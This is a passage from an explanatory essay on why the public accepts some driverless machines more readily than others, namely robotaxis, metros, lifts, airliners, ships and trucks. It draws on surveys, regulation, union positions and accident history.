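There are reasonable arguments for regulating robotaxis at state level. A robotaxi that crosses several towns in one trip can't easily follow different rules in each, and a city might ban a service that would reduce deaths in order to keep the votes of its taxi drivers. But a state agency may give too little weight to problems it doesn't have to deal with, such as a blocked fire station. Britain has tried to divide the power through its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024. The national government issues permits for driverless services that resemble taxis, but it needs the consent of the local taxi licensing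 authority, which in London is Transport for London.

### A human on board

Other American cities have considered requiring a person in the car. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed a rule that would have allowed driverless services only after a study of their effects and only with a human safety operator on board who could take over.

New York City gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025, on condition that a trained specialist sat behind the wheel. State law also prevented a driverless service. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the following month because it lacked support in the legislature.

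Drivers' unions have been among the main supporters of such rules. The Teamsters, a large transport workers' union, argued in Boston that driverless cars would destroy jobs and that a human operator would make them safer. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance opposed Hochul's plan, saying it threatened the livelihoods of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, many of whom are immigrants.

The rule would either preserve some jobs or keep robotaxis away, because a company that has to pay someone to sit in every car saves little by automating the driving. The safety argument is weaker, because Waymo's low crash rates come from cars with no human driver, and a person with nothing to do for hours is a poor emergency backup, as the crash in Tempe showed. An operator could still help when a car is stuck in front of a fire engine or a passenger falls ill. If that is the aim, a city could instead require the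 company to get staff to a stopped car within a few minutes, which would cost much less.

Disabled people have argued both for and against robotaxis. Many blind people support them because the cars let them travel without depending on a driver, and some say that human drivers have refused to carry their guide dogs. A ban would take away this independence. Wheelchair users have had less to gain, because most robotaxis have no ramp and nobody to help a passenger get in or secure a chair. Waymo has offered them human-driven vehicles instead. For some of these passengers, a trained attendant would be more useful than automation.

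Firefighters and police officers mostly want a way to make the cars move. A driverless car may not understand when they wave or shout at it, as they would at a human driver. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies to give emergency services a dedicated phone line and to direct their cars away from an area when officials tell them to. Since July 2026, it has also let police officers issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Previously, officers had no driver to ticket. The law gives cities' emergency workers some control over what the cars do, but it doesn't give cities a say in where the cars operate.

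### Cones and fires

Some opponents have acted against the cars directly. In 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would stop it, and invited others to try. Its members complained about the cars' driving, saying they blocked buses and emergency vehicles. They also had objections unrelated to driving, saying the cars recorded people in the street and kept cities dependent on cars when cities should be investing in public transport.

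Other attacks are harder to interpret. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo, and someone threw in a firework that set it on fire. The crowd gave no common reason. In June 2025, people burned several Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Some protesters objected to the cars' cameras because the police can ask the company for footage. The cars may also have been convenient targets because they had no driver to defend them.

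These attacks are a poor measure of public opinion, because a few dozen people can destroy a car in a city where thousands ride in driverless taxis every day. They do show that some hostility has little to do with crashes. A better safety record would not satisfy someone who objects to the cars' cameras or to the power of technology companies.

### Fewer admirers, more customers

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. YouGov measures impression as the share of people with a positive impression of a brand minus the share with a negative one, and consideration as the share who would consider the brand the next time they needed that kind of service.

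The scores could move apart because failures damage a company's reputation without changing what people do, or because the scores describe different people. A resident who never planned to ride may come to dislike Waymo after reading about its cars in construction zones, while someone else may start to consider riding because Waymo has just opened in her city.

Waymo's expansion alone could greatly increase the share of Americans who would consider a ride. Suppose 10% of Americans live in a city with Waymo in January and 20% do in December, and that 30% of people in those cities and nobody elsewhere would consider a ride. The national figure would double from 3% to 6%, even though the share in cities with Waymo stayed at 30%.

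Waymo's mileage gives a rough idea of how much people use it. Quartz reported that the fleet had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and the total was 271.3 million by the end of June. Waymo drove up to 51 million miles in those three months, about as many as in the period that IIHS studied. During the same months, its cars drove into construction zones 13 times and the company issued two recalls. Passengers clearly did not stop using it in large numbers. But some of those miles were driven without passengers, and the fleet was growing, so a modest loss of customers in any one city would be hard to see.

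A better test would follow the same customers before and after a widely reported failure. The freeway ban is an imperfect test because it also made many trips slower, so a fall in bookings could reflect fear, longer travel times or both.

Cruise's collapse also doesn't show whether riders would have kept using the service after the crash, because the DMV suspended the company's permits 22 days later, before riders had much time to decide.

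## Why does acceptance differ between trains, aircraft, ships and trucks?

Most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, but most would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. Since both groups are majorities, some people must be uncomfortable with the cars but comfortable with the trains. Something about trains must reassure them, because a general dislike of machines would apply to both.

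In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of the eight countries. The other seven were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026). Singapore was the outlier, with 43% positive about the technology.

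National differences like these are easy to exaggerate. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from AI, and the rest was between people in the same country.

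An older survey by the law firm Kennedys compared several kinds of vehicle in six places. London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* reports the share of people who were somewhat or very comfortable with each.

| | Australia | China | Hong Kong | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trains | 36% | 59% | 32% | 58% | 31% | 28% |
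| Driverless buses | 25% | 56% | 15% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| Driverless taxis | 25% | 55% | 15% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Commercial vehicles in platoons | 28% | 58% | 17% | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Owning a driverless car | 28% | 66% | 19% | 35% | 26% | 28% |

People in all six places were more comfortable with driverless trains than with driverless buses. Reluctance to give up driving can't explain this difference, because bus passengers don't drive the bus and so give up no more control than train passengers when the driver is removed.

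Experience with driverless trains might explain part of the difference. The gap was 26 points in Singapore, which has had a driverless metro line since 2003, and only 4 points in the United States, where few people ride a driverless train outside an airport. China doesn't fit this explanation as well, because it also had driverless metro lines but a gap of only 3 points.

Kennedys was surprised that so few Britons were comfortable with driverless trains, because London's Victoria line has used automatic driving since the 1960s. But a Victoria line train still has an operator in the cab, so many passengers have probably never noticed that it drives itself. The Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, has no driver but normally has a member of staff on each train. Londoners told YouGov they were most comfortable with much the same arrangement.

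### What passengers want staff for

Railways divide automation into grades. At grade 0, a driver controls the train by hand. Grade 1 adds equipment that can stop the train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake. At grade 2, the train runs by itself between stations while a driver in the cab supervises and takes over if something fails. Grade 3 has no driver but has a staff member on board, and grade 4 needs no staff on the train. A grade 2 driver is on the loop, much like the driver of a Level 2 car.

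Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 519 people in 23 countries for *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*. Grade 3 was the most popular choice at 47%, followed by grade 2 at 36%, and only 7% preferred grade 4, in which trains run unstaffed. The sample was 61% male, had an average age of 37 and came mostly from a paid online panel, so these percentages may not hold for Europe as a whole. Support for unstaffed trains could be even lower, since men and younger people tend to be less wary of driverless cars.

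Many of these people may have chosen grade 2 because a driver in the cab seems safest. However, the German Aerospace Center's *Autonomous rail transport* (2026) advised scepticism about grade 2 because supervising an automatic train is monotonous. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. Grade 3 avoids it by giving the person on board other work to do.

Many passengers seem to care about that other work. Borsci and colleagues review a French interview study in which people associated unstaffed trains with abandonment and vulnerability, particularly in a medical emergency. They also doubted that a supervisor in a distant control room would understand what was happening, or have time for them while handling several trains. Passengers in the German survey similarly wanted to know who would help them if the train broke down.

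Passengers may want staff on trains for reasons other than help. In an Australian study that Borsci and colleagues also review, more than 60% of participants wanted a fully automatic train to keep its driver's cabin, even if the cabin served no practical purpose. An empty cabin can't help a sick passenger, but it may have reassured participants that somebody could still drive the train if necessary.

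The German study of more than 1,500 participants found that acceptance depended on the journey. DLR's *Support for and acceptance of GoA3+ in passenger rail transport* gives separate figures for people who would tolerate driverless trains and people who would actively support them.

| Type of train | Would accept it | Would actively support it |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 53% | 22% |
| Regional | 44% | 19% |
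| Long-distance | 36% | 13% |

All these trains run on rails, so having a track of their own can't explain the differences. Long-distance trains go faster and stop less often, which leaves passengers further from help. They are also the least like the driverless metros some people already know. The survey doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

### When metros removed their drivers

At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 fully automated metro lines with a total length of 1,026 km, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international association of public transport. UITP expected the length to triple by 2023, but it reached only 1,686 km, or 9% of all metro track, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*.

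Converted lines show more about how people react to losing a driver than new lines do, because passengers on new lines never had one. Nuremberg opened a driverless line, the U3, in June 2008, then began converting the older U2, which shared some track with it. Müller's *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* describes the U2 as the first conventional metro line in the world to be converted to driverless trains without interrupting service. Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles* reports very positive results and no acceptance problems, though its account relies on the operator.

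Paris converted Line 1 to driverless trains in 2012 and later converted Line 4, which carries 700,000 passengers a day, Railway Gazette reported. For a time, trains with and without drivers ran together on Line 4, so a nervous passenger could have let a driverless train go and waited for one with a driver. Counting the people who did so would have been a simple test of fear.

Passengers on converted lines clearly rely on driverless trains, but this doesn't prove that they trust them. A commuter may have no other quick way to get to work, and many passengers at the back of a long train never saw the driver even before the conversion. To find out whether passengers trust driverless trains, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a conversion and compare them with passengers on a line that kept its drivers.

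RATP Dev sells metro automation, but its study *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* acknowledges that automation alone doesn't guarantee passenger satisfaction. Railway PRO's *Driverless metro, the new standard for major cities*, an article about the study, lists "a visible human presence when needed" among the things passengers expect. Automated metros can still provide this, because staff who no longer drive can walk through trains and stations.

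Safety before and after automation is also hard to compare. When Paris automated Lines 1 and 4, it installed doors along the platform edges, which keep people off the track. Any fall in accidents could be due to the doors rather than the automatic driving.

Serious failures have happened both with and without staff on board. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off in the wrong direction and injured more than a dozen people. The Yokohama operator put drivers on its trains for about three months, then returned to automatic driving.

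The worst of these cases, in Washington in June 2009, involved a train with an operator. The automatic control system failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it. The moving train's operator applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died, including her. Operators in Washington then drove by hand for about fifteen years, although the fault lay in the train-detection equipment and the crash had shown how little an operator could do at the last moment.

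### The lift attendant

Supporters of driverless cars often point out that people once feared lifts without attendants. In the 2015 version by the American radio programme *Planet Money*, such lifts existed by 1900, but passengers who found no attendant inside walked straight out. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators brought offices to a standstill. The industry won people over with advertisements, soothing recorded voices and a red stop button.

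This story is less convincing because many people rode lifts without an attendant decades before the strike. Manufacturers were already selling push-button lifts for private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s, and such lifts were common there by the 1920s.

Early push-button lifts could usually answer only one call at a time, which was enough for a small block of flats but not for an office tower during the morning rush. Tall buildings needed a system that could collect calls from many floors and divide them among several lifts. Manufacturers began selling such systems for large offices without attendants only around 1950. Until then, owners had a practical reason to keep attendants, regardless of how passengers felt.

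About 15,000 lift operators and other building workers did go on strike. The strike and rising wages gave landlords strong reasons to buy automatic lifts once they worked well enough. Fear probably slowed the change too, and a stop button and a telephone probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much without surveys from the time. The lift is decent evidence that people can get used to a machine without an operator, but poor evidence that advertising persuaded them.

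### One pilot or two

Passengers seem much less willing to fly without a pilot than to ride a train without a driver. In 2015, Scott Winter, Stephen Rice and colleagues reported that American and Indian participants were less willing to fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit, even when a pilot on the ground took over. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. About half said a cheaper ticket wouldn't persuade them.

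These answers are hypothetical, because no airline offers such a flight. In practice, regulators have had to consider whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two versions. In one, both pilots would work during take-off and landing, but one could rest during the cruise. In the other, a single pilot would fly the whole way. EASA cites the industry's needs and advances in unmanned aircraft as reasons for the project.

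A Dutch and German research team carried out the work and published its findings in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reports that EASA concluded nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two with current cockpits. According to *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM, 2025), the main problems were that a lone pilot could become ill, get tired or fall asleep, and would have nobody to check their work.

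An invented example shows why pilot illness matters so much. Suppose each pilot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming unable to fly during a flight, and airlines make 30 million flights a year. With one pilot per aircraft, about 300 flights a year would have no pilot able to fly. With two pilots, this would happen about once every 330 years if their illnesses were unrelated. The real benefit of a second pilot is smaller because some causes, such as a loss of cabin pressure, can affect both at once. A train whose driver collapses can stop on the track, but an airliner has to keep flying until someone or something lands it.

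AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor their health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups before it reconsiders single-pilot flights. The agency does not expect such flights within the next decade, according to AFM. Airbus responded that it expected to keep a well-rested human pilot in command for the foreseeable future, which would still allow a second pilot to be asleep.

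Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association called it a "reality check", and in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA described its members' safety concerns as "now supported by science". IFALPA's claim slightly overstates the finding, because failing to show that one pilot is as safe as two does not show that one is unsafe. The unions also have jobs to protect, but a regulator still has good reason to refuse a change when the safety case for it is incomplete.

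The European Cockpit Association regards single-pilot airline operations as stalled only for now, according to Flyer's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Airlines would still save money by employing fewer pilots, so the pressure to try again is likely to continue.

### Cargo without a crew

Ships and trucks mostly carry goods, so removing the crew leaves fewer people who could be hurt. The remaining danger is to other people, who don't get the benefit of a ride.

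For ships, the best-known example is the *Yara Birkeland*, a small electric container ship in Norway. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, whom the owner planned to remove gradually. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to introduce a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032. A crewless ship would have trouble rescuing people in distress at sea, which is one of a captain's oldest duties.

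There is little evidence about what the public thinks of crewless cargo ships. In the Kennedys survey, 20% of Australians were comfortable with boats without a captain and 25% with driverless taxis, but people may have imagined themselves as passengers. Crewless cargo ships have attracted much less protest than robotaxis, perhaps because few people have to share the water with one.

Everyone who uses a motorway shares the road with trucks. A loaded truck needs much more distance to stop than a car, and can do more damage if it fails to. Yet people in the Kennedys survey were about as comfortable with platoons (convoys of linked commercial vehicles that follow one another closely) as with driverless cars. The two aren't quite equivalent, since a platoon may have a human driver at the front.

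In May 2025, the American company Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put a human observer back in the seat because Paccar, which makes the trucks, asked it to. Aurora maintained that its system could drive safely without the observer.

Unions have tried to make human operators compulsory. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained operator in heavy self-driving vehicles, with strong support from the Teamsters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, the state's DMV proposed rules that would let companies test and use heavy driverless trucks. A bill introduced in Congress the same year would allow trucks to cross state lines with no human on board. Such a law would probably be unpopular in Texas, judging by RABA's poll on human operators.

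A truck driver also has duties besides driving. Federal rules require someone to put warning signals on the road around a truck that has broken down. A driverless truck can't do that, so Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in 2024 but granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. The German rail researchers found the same kind of problem on a larger scale, identifying more than 100 tasks that drivers and other train staff perform. Some of these tasks appear in no regulations, and the researchers learned of them only when staff described their work.

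### Track, stopping, familiarity, staff and severity

Five features might explain why people accept some of these machines more readily than others.

| | Separate track | Can it stop safely? | Familiar without an operator? | Staff on board now | People a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | Yes, though it may trap people | Almost everywhere | No | A few |
| Metro | Yes | Usually | In some cities | Varies | Many |
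| Long-distance train | Mostly | Usually, but perhaps far from help | Rarely | Yes | Many |
| Airliner | No, but controllers keep aircraft apart | Only after landing | No | Yes | Hundreds |
| Cargo ship | No | Slowly, and it may drift | No | Almost always | Crew and people on other vessels |
| Heavy truck | No | Needs a long distance and a safe place | Rarely | Usually | Several |
| Robotaxi | No | Usually, but it may block traffic | In some cities | No | A few |

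The severity of a failure does not explain why acceptance differs between trains and cars. A train crash can kill many more people than a taxi crash, yet Londoners are not more afraid of a driverless Tube than of a driverless taxi. Severity may still matter for aircraft, because a failure can be catastrophic and people dread risks they cannot control.

The evidence that staff matter is the most direct, because people repeatedly ask for them in surveys. But many people will travel without them, as hundreds of thousands do every day on Paris trains with no staff on board. Passengers want staff partly for reasons unrelated to driving, so good help at stations and a quick answer to an emergency call may satisfy some of them. In the European survey, people who accepted remote communication as a substitute for staff were more supportive of autonomous trains.

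The familiarity explanation also has reasonable support, though mostly from comparisons that can't separate cause from effect. polisMOBILITY's *Autonomous and connected driving in public transport* reports that in a neighbourhood that tried driverless shuttles, 75% of users and 47% of other residents had a positive opinion. As with robotaxis, people who already liked the idea were probably more likely to ride the shuttles. The converted metros and the lift are stronger evidence because nearly everyone on the line or in the building had to use them, including people who would never have volunteered.

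A separate track probably increases acceptance too. It would explain why people are more comfortable with driverless trains than driverless buses, and it removes most of the unexpected situations that worried Londoners about robotaxis. But driverless trains are also more familiar than buses without drivers, so the surveys can't show how much of the gap is due to the track. The ability to stop safely is the least tested explanation. It could explain why people are reluctant to fly without a pilot, but so could the severity of a plane crash and the unfamiliarity of pilotless aircraft.

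These features are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Lifts do well on nearly all of them, and airliners do badly on most. Researchers could separate two of them by running a driverless bus on a closed busway and in ordinary traffic, with and without an attendant, and offering rides on each version to people chosen at random. If people were happy to ride without an attendant on the busway but not in traffic, a city could decide where it needed to keep staff.
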